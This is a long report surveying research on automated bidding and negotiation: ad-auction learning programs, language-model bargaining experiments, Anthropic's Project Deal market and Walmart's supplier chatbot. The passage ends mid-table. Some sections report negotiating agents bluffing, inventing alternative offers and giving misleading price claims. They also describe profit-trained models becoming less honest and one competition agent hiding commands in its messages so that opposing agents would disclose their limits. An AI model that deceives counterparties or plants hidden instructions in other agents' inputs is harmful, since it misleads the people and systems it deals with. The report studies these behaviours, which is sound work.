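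The price is so low because the losing program earns nothing whether it bids 5 cents or 50. It never learns to prefer 50, so its bids stay scattered, and the winner pays whatever the loser happens to bid. Kolumbus and Nisan find that advertisers do best by telling the truth in first-price auctions. The winner of those auctions pays about what the slot is worth to the loser, so if the first advertiser won by overstating its value, it would pay 50 cents for something it values at 40.

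*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a false report can work like moving first. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each tells a learning program its cost. In the table, which scales up the paper's numbers, the price is $120 minus the total number of units, and each unit actually costs $60.

| Reported costs | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
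|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report $60 | 20 | 20 | $400 | $400 |
| Firm 1 reports $45, firm 2 reports $60 | 30 | 15 | $450 | $225 |
| Both report $48 | 24 | 24 | $288 | $288 |

Firm 1's false report makes its program produce more, and firm 2's program learns to produce less in response. Firm 1 then has a reason to correct the report, because with firm 2 producing 15 units, it would earn about $506 by cutting its output to 22.5. But firm 2's program would soon expand again, so the false report raises firm 1's profit only if firm 1 keeps it in place. That makes the report a commitment, and firm 2's program adapts to it without ever seeing it. If both firms misreport, they settle on reports of $48, and both do worse than if they had reported truthfully.

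These results come from theory and simulations. Field data provide only limited evidence on whether real advertisers can outdo a platform's software. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) compared the bids that advertisers chose with those the platform recommended. On average, advertisers who followed the recommendations less often did no better than those who followed them more often. The study had to infer what the advertising was worth to each advertiser from that advertiser's own bids. This should have made those bids look good, so the result is fairly discouraging for advertisers who hope to outdo the platform. But rejecting a recommended bid differs from misreporting a value to a program that then does the bidding.

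### Can the platform bind itself?

An advertiser that uses the platform's software tells the platform, which is also the seller, what it is willing to pay. In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both work at Google, ask what happens if the platform can't commit to ignoring this information. In their model, the platform announces a minimum price, advertisers submit their bids or targets, and the platform may then change the minimum.

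Suppose the shop with seven slots is now the only bidder, and the prices are minimums set by the websites. If the shop bids just under $8 per sale, it expects to buy three slots for $12. But once the platform has seen the bid, it can raise its own minimum to match and collect almost $24 for those slots, cutting the shop's profit from $12 to almost nothing.

A target of $4 protects the shop. If the platform raises the minimum to $4, the three slots cost $14, which is over the target, so the software buys only two. The platform collects $8 instead of $12. The platform would lose money by breaking its promise, so the shop doesn't need to trust it.

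Mehta and Perlroth use this to explain why profit-seeking advertisers choose targets at all. Bids and targets are equally good for an advertiser if the platform can bind itself to its announced rules, but a target is better if the advertiser doubts that the platform can do so. They prove that this also holds for several competing bidders, provided the platform can adjust the minimum separately for each slot and advertiser.

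The argument assumes that the platform's software keeps to the target. This seems reasonable because an advertiser can compare its bill with its sales much more easily than it can check how the platform set thousands of minimum prices. The model covers only one round of bidding. Mehta and Perlroth point out that real advertisers can run experiments over time and that outside auditors can check the auctions, so a platform may be better able to commit than it is in the model.

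In the US government's monopoly case over Google's search business, the Department of Justice argued that Google used "knobs and tunings" to raise prices. Its trial slides quoted testimony from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. A lawyer had asked him whether a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing the algorithm that runs it, and Varian answered, "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer." Google replied that having such controls didn't prove monopoly power. In August 2024 the judge ruled against Google and found that it had charged prices above the competitive level for search text ads. This conduct differs from that in Mehta and Perlroth's model, where the platform reads one advertiser's bid and then raises that advertiser's minimum price.

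### Why eBay bidders wait

Buyers on eBay also have a simple autobidder. A buyer enters a maximum, and the site raises the buyer's bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. Many buyers wait until the last few seconds to enter their maximum, even though entering it early might seem harmless under this system.

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a camera, and a rival has entered $40 but would go to $90 if outbid in time. If the buyer enters $100 a day before the end, the rival keeps raising its bid and the buyer pays about $90. If the buyer enters $100 with three seconds left, the buyer pays about $40, but a bid that late may not arrive in time.

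The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared auctions on eBay, which ended at a fixed time, with those on Amazon's former auction site, which stayed open longer if someone bid near the end. Late bids were much more common on eBay, as one would expect if buyers were trying to leave their rivals no time to respond.

An early bid on eBay shows rivals that they need to bid more, but it doesn't force them to give way as A's claim to 70 of the 100 does. An ad auction lasts less than a second, so advertisers can't wait until the last second to bid, as eBay bidders can. But their bids may still give information to the platform, which also runs the next auction.

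### Learning to bid low

Bidders would all gain if they all bid less, and simulated bidders can learn to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs compete in a million auctions for a slot worth $1 to each. The programs could bid from 5 to 95 cents in 5-cent steps. They ended up at the competitive bid of 95 cents in second-price auctions, but bid 24 cents on average in first-price auctions.

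The programs kept no record of earlier auctions, so they couldn't punish each other. Their bids fell because of how they learned. If both have been bidding 30 cents and one tries 40, it wins every time, so the other has to raise its bid too. Once both bid 40, each earns less than when they shared the wins at 30, and they start trying other bids. In a first-price auction, the winning program earns more by lowering its bid to just above the other's, which helps bring both bids back down, but in a second-price auction lowering the winning bid saves nothing.

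Telling both programs the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions competitive again. A program can then calculate that a bid of 30 cents would have earned nothing against a bid of 40, and it lowers its estimate of what a 30-cent bid earns. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display ad auctions from second-price to first-price.

Kolumbus and Nisan found nearly the reverse, with competitive prices in first-price auctions and low ones in second-price auctions. Two differences between the studies help reconcile the results. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs could calculate what every other bid would have earned, and the same ability made first-price auctions competitive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study. The low second-price revenue came from two advertisers with different values, one of whom always lost and so had no reason to bid high, whereas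 Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had equal values.

Other simulations suggest that low bidding depends on the conditions. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), first-price bids rose when the two programs used different learning methods, and revenue recovered when the programs had different settings or faced more bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that the number of bidders affected revenue far more than the type of auction. The type of auction made almost no difference with Q-learning programs, but first-price auctions brought in more revenue than second-price ones when programs spread a budget over many auctions. Many real autobidders work to a budget, so the average bid of 24 cents is a poor guide to how they would bid.

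### One agency, several advertisers

Many advertisers leave their bidding to a marketing agency, and the same agency may bid on behalf of competitors in one auction. In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) analyze this theoretically for search engine auctions, which sell several slots at once. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second-best, and so on. For each click, a bidder pays the bid just below its own.

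In one example, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1 and compete for four slots. An agency bids for the first and third advertisers, and the others bid for themselves.

| Slot | Clicks | Price per click without the agency | Price per click with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $3.15 | $2.90 |
| 2 | 10 | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| 3 | 5 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 4 | 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
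| Total paid | | $96 | $86 |

The agency lowers the third advertiser's bid from $2.30 to $1.80. That advertiser keeps the same slot at the same price, but the second advertiser, who isn't a client, immediately saves $5. The second slot is now a better deal, so the second advertiser has less reason to compete for the first slot and lowers its own bid from $3.15 to $2.90. This saves the agency's other client $5.

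The agency is the leader here. It commits to keeping the third bid low and, unlike the fast firm in Brown and MacKay's model, gives up nothing by doing so. But it must keep that bid low long enough for the second advertiser to adjust.

The clients don't have to ask for this or know about it. Someone who saw only the bids couldn't detect it, because competing advertisers would bid exactly the same amounts if the third valued a click at $2, so the model is hard to test with auction records alone. But Decarolis and colleagues note that seven agency networks in the United States bid through central trading desks, so the same organization increasingly bid for several advertisers in one auction.

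### When coordinated bids lower prices

Low bids reduce the platform's revenue but may help shoppers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two sellers whose Q-learning programs chose a product's price and a bid for the sponsored slot at the top of the search results. Some shoppers looked only at that slot, while the rest compared both products.

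When every shopper compared both products, the programs charged about 1.70, well above the competitive price of 1.47. When most shoppers looked only at the top slot, the programs charged less than the competitive price. Competing sellers would bid heavily for such a valuable slot and raise their prices to cover the cost. The programs learned to keep their bids low instead, and with lower costs, they earned more by charging less. In the simulation, the platform couldn't fix the low bids by setting a minimum, because the programs settled just below it. It could recover some of the lost revenue by charging a higher commission on sales.

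Zhao and Berman then looked for the same pattern in real prices. They collected Amazon results for 2,382 popular search terms between April 2024 and April 2025. For each term, they estimated how far down the page shoppers looked and what share of sellers used pricing algorithms. The table gives average prices calculated from their regression.

| | Fewer sellers using algorithms | More sellers using algorithms |
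|---|---|---|
| Shoppers look at more products | $30 | $33 |
| Shoppers stop sooner | $94 | $74 |

When more sellers used algorithms, prices were about $20 lower where shoppers stopped looking sooner and slightly higher where they looked further. The pattern held when Zhao and Berman compared search terms within the same product category.

The evidence fits Zhao and Berman's prediction, but they describe it as correlational. Different search terms bring up different goods, so a $94 product and a $74 product may simply cost different amounts to make. They also had to infer which sellers used algorithms from whether a product's price moved with the market average, and a shared change in costs could produce the same movement. Most importantly, they couldn't see the sellers' bids, so the data don't show whether lower advertising costs contributed to the lower prices.

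## Do language models bargain from fixed positions?

An autobidder submits a bid that wins or loses. A language model can also bargain, making offers and arguing for them until the other side accepts or gives up. In the usual experiment, one model plays a buyer and another a seller, and each has a private limit. If the buyer will pay at most 60 and the seller will take no less than 40, both gain at any price in between, and the 20 between the limits is the surplus. The two take turns making offers for a limited number of rounds, and neither gets anything if they don't agree. Researchers mostly report how often the two agree and how they divide the surplus. At a price of 55, for example, the seller gets 15 of the 20, or 75%.

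*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early bargaining experiment with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The agents reached a deal in about 92% of negotiations, on average close to the midpoint between their limits. In initial trials they sometimes compromised on those limits, so the researchers added repeated reminders that a limit was absolute.

An owner could use a false limit to commit an agent to a position, much as Schelling's house buyer used a bet to rule out paying more than $16,000. This works only if the agent keeps to the limit, as most newer models do. In *PieArena* (2026), most of the models tested never accepted a deal worse than walking away, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respected their limits about 98% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so 95% of the time. But a limit doesn't determine how firmly an agent bargains before reaching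 it.

### Stock opening prices

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, compared six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To test for anchoring, the pull of an opening number on the final agreement, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller's limit varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The researchers expressed each opening offer and final price as a position between the two limits. The correlation between opening offer and final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, and many games ended close to the opening offer.

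The sellers' opening offers clustered on a few round numbers, especially 50, regardless of their limits. Suppose two sellers with limits of 22 and 38 each sell at 50 to a buyer who would pay up to 70. The first gets 58% of the surplus and the second gets 38%.

This clustering makes the correlations harder to interpret. If every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 48, there would be no differences in price for the opening offers to explain. But the limits would still vary from game to game, so the positions of 50 and 48 between those limits would rise and fall together, and the correlation would be almost perfect. Some of the measured anchoring could come from this. Randomizing the opening offers would give a cleaner test.

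An agent may also open at a predictable price and then concede quickly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured this for five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3. As sellers, the models opened at two to three times their own limit. Whether selling or buying, they then gave up between 43% and 67% of the remaining surplus in each round. At 50% per round, an agent has an eighth of the original surplus left to concede after three rounds.

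Opening high and conceding slowly both seem to have helped. As a seller, o3 opened highest and took 77% of the surplus when it reached a deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about the same level as DeepSeek-V3 but conceded more slowly, and it took 73% compared with DeepSeek's 50%.

### Do models respond to bargaining strength?

A negotiator with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a better price than one who is desperate to sell. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this with the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. In the basic version, neither side had an advantage, and people in an earlier experiment had typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both roles, settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

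The buyers' offers centered on $225,000 for all four models. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, the median deal was also $225,000, so the seller usually gave up the whole surplus, even though the same model could be firm as a buyer. Some sellers had revealed their limits early, against their instructions.

Shah and colleagues then gave one side or the other a strong or weak position by changing its alternatives and time pressure. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars.

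| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Prices should rise with the seller's bargaining strength and fall with the buyer's. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers fit this pattern. With o4-mini, weak sellers got almost $9,000 more than strong ones. The description of the house and its neighborhood gave neither side an advantage, but removing it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's median price to $225,000 in every scenario. The wording of the task thus affected the price more than either side's bargaining strength did.

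These are fixed stances, but nothing bound the models to them, and a firm in a strong position would lose money by using such an agent. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is weak because it comes from four small models from one company. Newer models do respond to at least one kind of bargaining strength, as Liang and Xu's experiment below shows.

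### Agents that give way

In other experiments, language models were quick to compromise. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colors. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first could trade it for the second's green chip, and they would gain $0.30 and $0.40 respectively.

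The researchers repeated the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a conventional program that calculated its most profitable offer from earlier replies. In the three-color version, people captured 59% of the possible gains and language models 62%. The conventional program captured up to 80%, depending on the version. It made demanding offers that were often rejected, while the language models made modest offers that were usually accepted. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show whether the conventional program could have exploited the language models.

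Instructions can make the same model tougher or softer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, run from MIT, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations, and in more than 180,000 by the time the study appeared in a journal, according to MIT Sloan. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as assertiveness and competitive tactics.

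Warm agents reached more deals but got less from the deals they reached than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, the warm agents' extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. A later abstract of *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that long conversations, which were associated with dominance, often ended without a deal. Dominance therefore involves the same tradeoff as claiming 70 of the 100, which succeeds only if the other side accepts 30. The contestants chose their own instructions, though, so the warm agents may have differed from the others in ways besides warmth.

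The agent that claimed the most value did so by hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they might offer, then answering any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" It could hold out safely because it knew how far the other side would go. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents.

### Writing patience into a prompt

An owner can also strengthen an agent's position by making it more patient. Economists usually explain this with Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and each has a patience of 0.7, meaning that 10 in the next round is worth only 7 now. A makes the first offer and keeps x. If B refuses, B can make the next offer and keep x instead, which is worth 0.7x to B now. A therefore has to offer B 0.7x and keeps the rest:

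x = 100 − 0.7x

This gives A about 58.8 and B 41.2, and B accepts at once.

Suppose A hands the negotiation to an agent with a patience of 0.9, and B's agent knows this. If B's agent refuses the first offer and makes its own, it must give A's agent 90% of what that agent could get by waiting another round. B therefore gains less by refusing, so A's agent can keep 81.1. The table shows all four combinations, with A's share first.

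| | B's agent: 0.7 | B's agent: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent: 0.7 | 58.8, 41.2 | 27.0, 73.0 |
| A's agent: 0.9 | 81.1, 18.9 | 52.6, 47.4 |

Each owner does better by writing 0.9, whatever the other writes. If both do, they split the 100 almost evenly, with A getting 52.6. That is much less harmful than both claiming 70, because in theory the agents still agree immediately. But if they take until the third round, the deal is worth only 49% as much to owners whose real patience is 0.7, so A's share is worth about 26, or 18 if they take until the fourth.

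In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain when prompts assign them a level of patience. A buyer and a seller had ten rounds to agree on how many units to trade and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompts told each agent both patience levels, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

| | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's average share |
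|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The models responded to bargaining strength, but only about 40% as much as the theory predicts. They tended to move the split toward the middle.

In Liang and Xu's study, patience, the model's capability, the buyer's demand and the choice of first proposer together explained about 15% of the variation in the split across individual deals. They report that patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. Patience had a large effect on the average split, but it left most of the variation across deals unexplained.

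Part of the rest depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's figure is high partly because its models conceded a lot as sellers. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest OpenAI and Google models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which typically claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer, kept 48% when selling to the other two companies' models.

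#### Does it pay to exaggerate?

Liang and Xu also calculated what each owner would earn if the patience in the prompt differed from the owner's own. They kept the other side's agent at 0.9. Seven of the nine models earned more with a prompt of 0.9 for sellers whose real patience was 0.7, as the theory predicts. Only three did so for buyers with the same real patience, while four did best with the true value of 0.7 and two with 0.4.

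When a buyer's real patience was 0.9, five of the nine models did better with a prompt that made them less patient, possibly because less patient agents settle sooner. Each comparison picks the best of three settings, so chance could exaggerate some of the gains from changing the prompt. Still, an owner can't safely assume that the most patient agent will earn the most.

Liang and Xu did not study what happens when both owners choose their prompts strategically, but their results suggest that it could cause delay. Agreement took 3.4 rounds on average when both agents were at 0.9, compared with 2.6 when the buyer was at 0.4. It took 4.0 rounds when the prompt didn't mention any cost of delay. The extra rounds hardly matter if each takes a few seconds, but they could matter a lot if managers have to review every offer.

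#### How binding is a prompt?

The clearest example of commitment by delegation in these bargaining experiments is an agent prompted to be patient, which resembles the insurance company in Schelling's example. Its owner sets this patience before the negotiation begins, the other side knows about it, and the other side's agent concedes.

In this experiment, though, the researchers guaranteed that the other side's information was true. A real owner could falsely claim to have a patient agent, or could rewrite the prompt when talks stalled. To make the commitment believable, an owner might have to let an outsider verify the prompt and prevent changes until the talks ended. Liang and Xu leave open whether the effect persists when an agent doesn't know its opponent's patience.

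The agent must also be able to carry out its instructions. Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose money, but 19% of negotiations between the weakest models still ended with one side losing money. For GPT-4o mini, the model in the MIT competition, the figure was 36%. The strongest models made no such mistakes. Stronger models may also hold out longer. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini kept 48% when selling to GPT-5.2. Negotiations lasted about 0.4 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller.

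None of these experiments gave agents a way to bind themselves during the talks, for example by posting a deposit that they would lose if they improved their offer. Some agents could threaten to walk away, but nothing made them carry out the threat. Liang and Xu gave both sides an outside option of zero to keep such threats out of the results. They suggest that a limit on the number of rounds might work as a commitment, but they haven't tested it.

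### Buyers who take the first offer

In one simulated market, language models acting for buyers usually accepted the first offer they received. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents contacted agents for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions and paid for an order. The customers' agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 favored the first proposal least, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%.

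Taking the first offer hurts a customer only when a better one is on its way. When businesses are identical, as they were in Bansal and colleagues' test of whether search order mattered, the customer loses nothing. There is some indirect evidence of harm in other cases. When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, Claude Sonnet 4's customers were 65% worse off, while GPT-4o's were only 4% worse off. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals.

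A business that sells to such agents benefits from moving first, even without committing to its price. It doesn't need to convince them that the price is final, because they rarely wait to see whether a competitor will offer less. As in Brown and MacKay's pricing model, the business with the fastest software has the advantage, but here speed helps because the agents usually buy before a rival's price can affect their choice.

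The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Customers could also tell their agents to collect several offers before choosing.

### Bluffing, and the advantage of not knowing

An agent that can't bind itself can still pretend to have a firm limit. In Shah and colleagues' house sales, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied bluffing more closely with five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over cheap groceries. Each round, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's.

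In some versions, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range its opponent's was drawn from. A separate model with access to all the facts rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, with average scores of 2.3 to 2.7, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them.

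The bluffs were not profitable. The uninformed side did better with all five models, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus.

| Buyer's share of the surplus | Both informed | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
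| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this partly by the opening offers. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $2.00 and the buyer's is $2.30. An informed buyer knows the seller won't accept $1.40. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might offer $1.40, and would then have to raise the offer further to reach a price that favors the seller. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. Informed agents facing uninformed ones opened more softly than when both were informed, and they conceded more.

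Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to a commitment, citing Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. The uninformed agents did finish ahead, as a committed bargainer might, but nothing stopped them from giving way, and they conceded more than they did when they knew both limits. They finished ahead because they started further away and their informed opponents didn't wait for them to come closer. A more patient opponent might have reversed the result. The experiment also used the same model on both sides, so it didn't test how these agents would do against a different model or a person.

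In GPT-5.2's negotiations, the messages mattered less than the offers. When the researchers removed the messages, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, while the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

Training can produce much tougher bargainers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Trained buyers and sellers got better prices from untrained opponents but became less honest, although the training did not reward deception. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favor and the two sides reached fewer deals, lowering their combined gains by up to 14% of the surplus. Without messages, one trained seller still held out for a high price, but its agreement rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

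## What have automated negotiators done with real goods and contracts?

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade things that its employees actually owned, unlike the imaginary houses and groceries in those bargaining experiments. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 volunteers at the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents, which posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack. Once trading started, the volunteers couldn't approve deals or step in.

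Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, including the real one, whose deals the volunteers carried out, Claude Opus 4.5 represented every volunteer. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The volunteers learned of this comparison only afterwards. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Across all four markets, they made 782 deals.

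| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item sold for $12. Anthropic warns that these differences could overstate how much better Opus bargained, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities.

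### A high opening price or a tough stance?

In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer bargain it down to $35. Both agents worked from the same interview with the owner, and their opening prices account for $20 of the $30 difference. The Opus agent didn't need to hold firm, because buyers bid above its asking price.

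A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The Opus agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and Opus immediately came down $10 to split the difference. In both of these two sales, a high opening price explains the result better than a refusal to concede, though Anthropic picked them as illustrations and they may not be typical.

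Some volunteers asked Claude to bargain in a friendly way, while one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more than other sellers, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

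This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but people chose their own instructions. The aggressive sellers may have owned more valuable things. The estimates are also imprecise: the p-value for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, which doesn't rule out a saving as large as the one from using Opus. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra did find an effect of prompts, and dominant agents claimed more in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. An aggressive instruction also doesn't commit the agent, because the agent could still accept any price its owner allowed and the other side never saw the instruction.

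The market was also friendly. The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap items with money from their employer, and one of them wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that refused to budge might do worse against strangers. In 97% of the simulated negotiation scenarios in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), the other side walked away from an agent that never conceded. Most online sales also have fixed prices, as Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out, so an advantage in haggling may not carry over to them.

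People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. An owner who can't tell that an agent bargains badly has little reason to replace it or give it firmer limits.

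### Walmart's chatbot for suppliers

Companies have used negotiating software on real contracts for longer. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. In 2019 it licensed a chatbot from Pactum to bargain with the people who run these smaller suppliers. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes the first real trial, which began in Canada in January 2021 and covered goods Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts.

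The chatbot traded contract terms. Walmart wanted to pay suppliers later or get a discount for paying early. In return, it could promise 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, giving up its right to end it immediately. It also offered some suppliers a chance to sell it more. Walmart's staff had to decide in advance how much of one term they would give for another. According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts begin each project by working out these trade-offs, which they call the "value function".

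Suppose paying 15 days later is worth $300 to Walmart and costs the supplier $200, while 60 days' notice costs Walmart $100 and is worth $250 to the supplier. If they trade one for the other, Walmart gains $200 and the supplier gains $50. If Walmart has set the software to secure a gain of at least $150, the software can offer the supplier at most another $50.

Suppliers could make counteroffers and take their time, but the script didn't let them return to earlier steps. Some disliked this restriction, which may have stopped them from reopening points they had already conceded.

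| | Canadian trial | Later results, after expansion to three more countries |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that reached a deal | 64% | 68% |
| Average saving for Walmart | 1.5% | 3% |

Walmart had expected the trial to pay for itself if 20% of suppliers agreed. Eighty-nine suppliers took part, and negotiations lasted 11 days on average. But Walmart's buyers had picked suppliers where they saw clear room for better terms, so the share that reached a deal might not be the same among other suppliers. The article describes no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much a human buyer would have saved.

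The savings figures come from people with a stake in the project. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article, ran the project at Walmart. One of Pactum's founders told Fortune (2021) that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3% saving to Pactum and adds that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

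### What the newer systems may decide alone

Companies give negotiation software different amounts of authority. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that a person still approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Walmart gives its software the most authority, letting it settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval.

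By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and signing binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). That month, Procurement Magazine (2026) described how Walmart uses Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Important suppliers still negotiate with people.

Pactum now sells what it calls campaigns. Its *Capture savings* explains that a client sets its request and limits once, and the software then negotiates with every supplier on the list. Applying the same limits to many suppliers could make those limits more believable, because an exception for one supplier might lead others to ask for the same. But this works only if suppliers know the limits are shared. Where a person approves the final deal, as at Maersk, a supplier may hope to get past the software's limit by appealing to that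 person.

None of these accounts gives the limits, the transcripts, or the reasons about a third of Walmart's suppliers didn't agree. They also don't report how often staff loosened a limit after a supplier refused. Without that information, an outsider can't tell a firm limit from an opening demand.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

Payment systems for AI agents make some limits much harder for the agent to break. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Under AP2, a shopper who won't be present for the purchase signs a mandate beforehand that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. In an example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shopper authorizes up to $200 for a pair of limited-edition sneakers, and the mandate expires after an hour.

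The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs an order at that price. The agent then signs its own mandates for this order and sends different parts of them to different companies.

| What the shopper fixes in advance | Who checks it | What the merchant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable items and quantities | Merchant | The relevant items, after signing its price |
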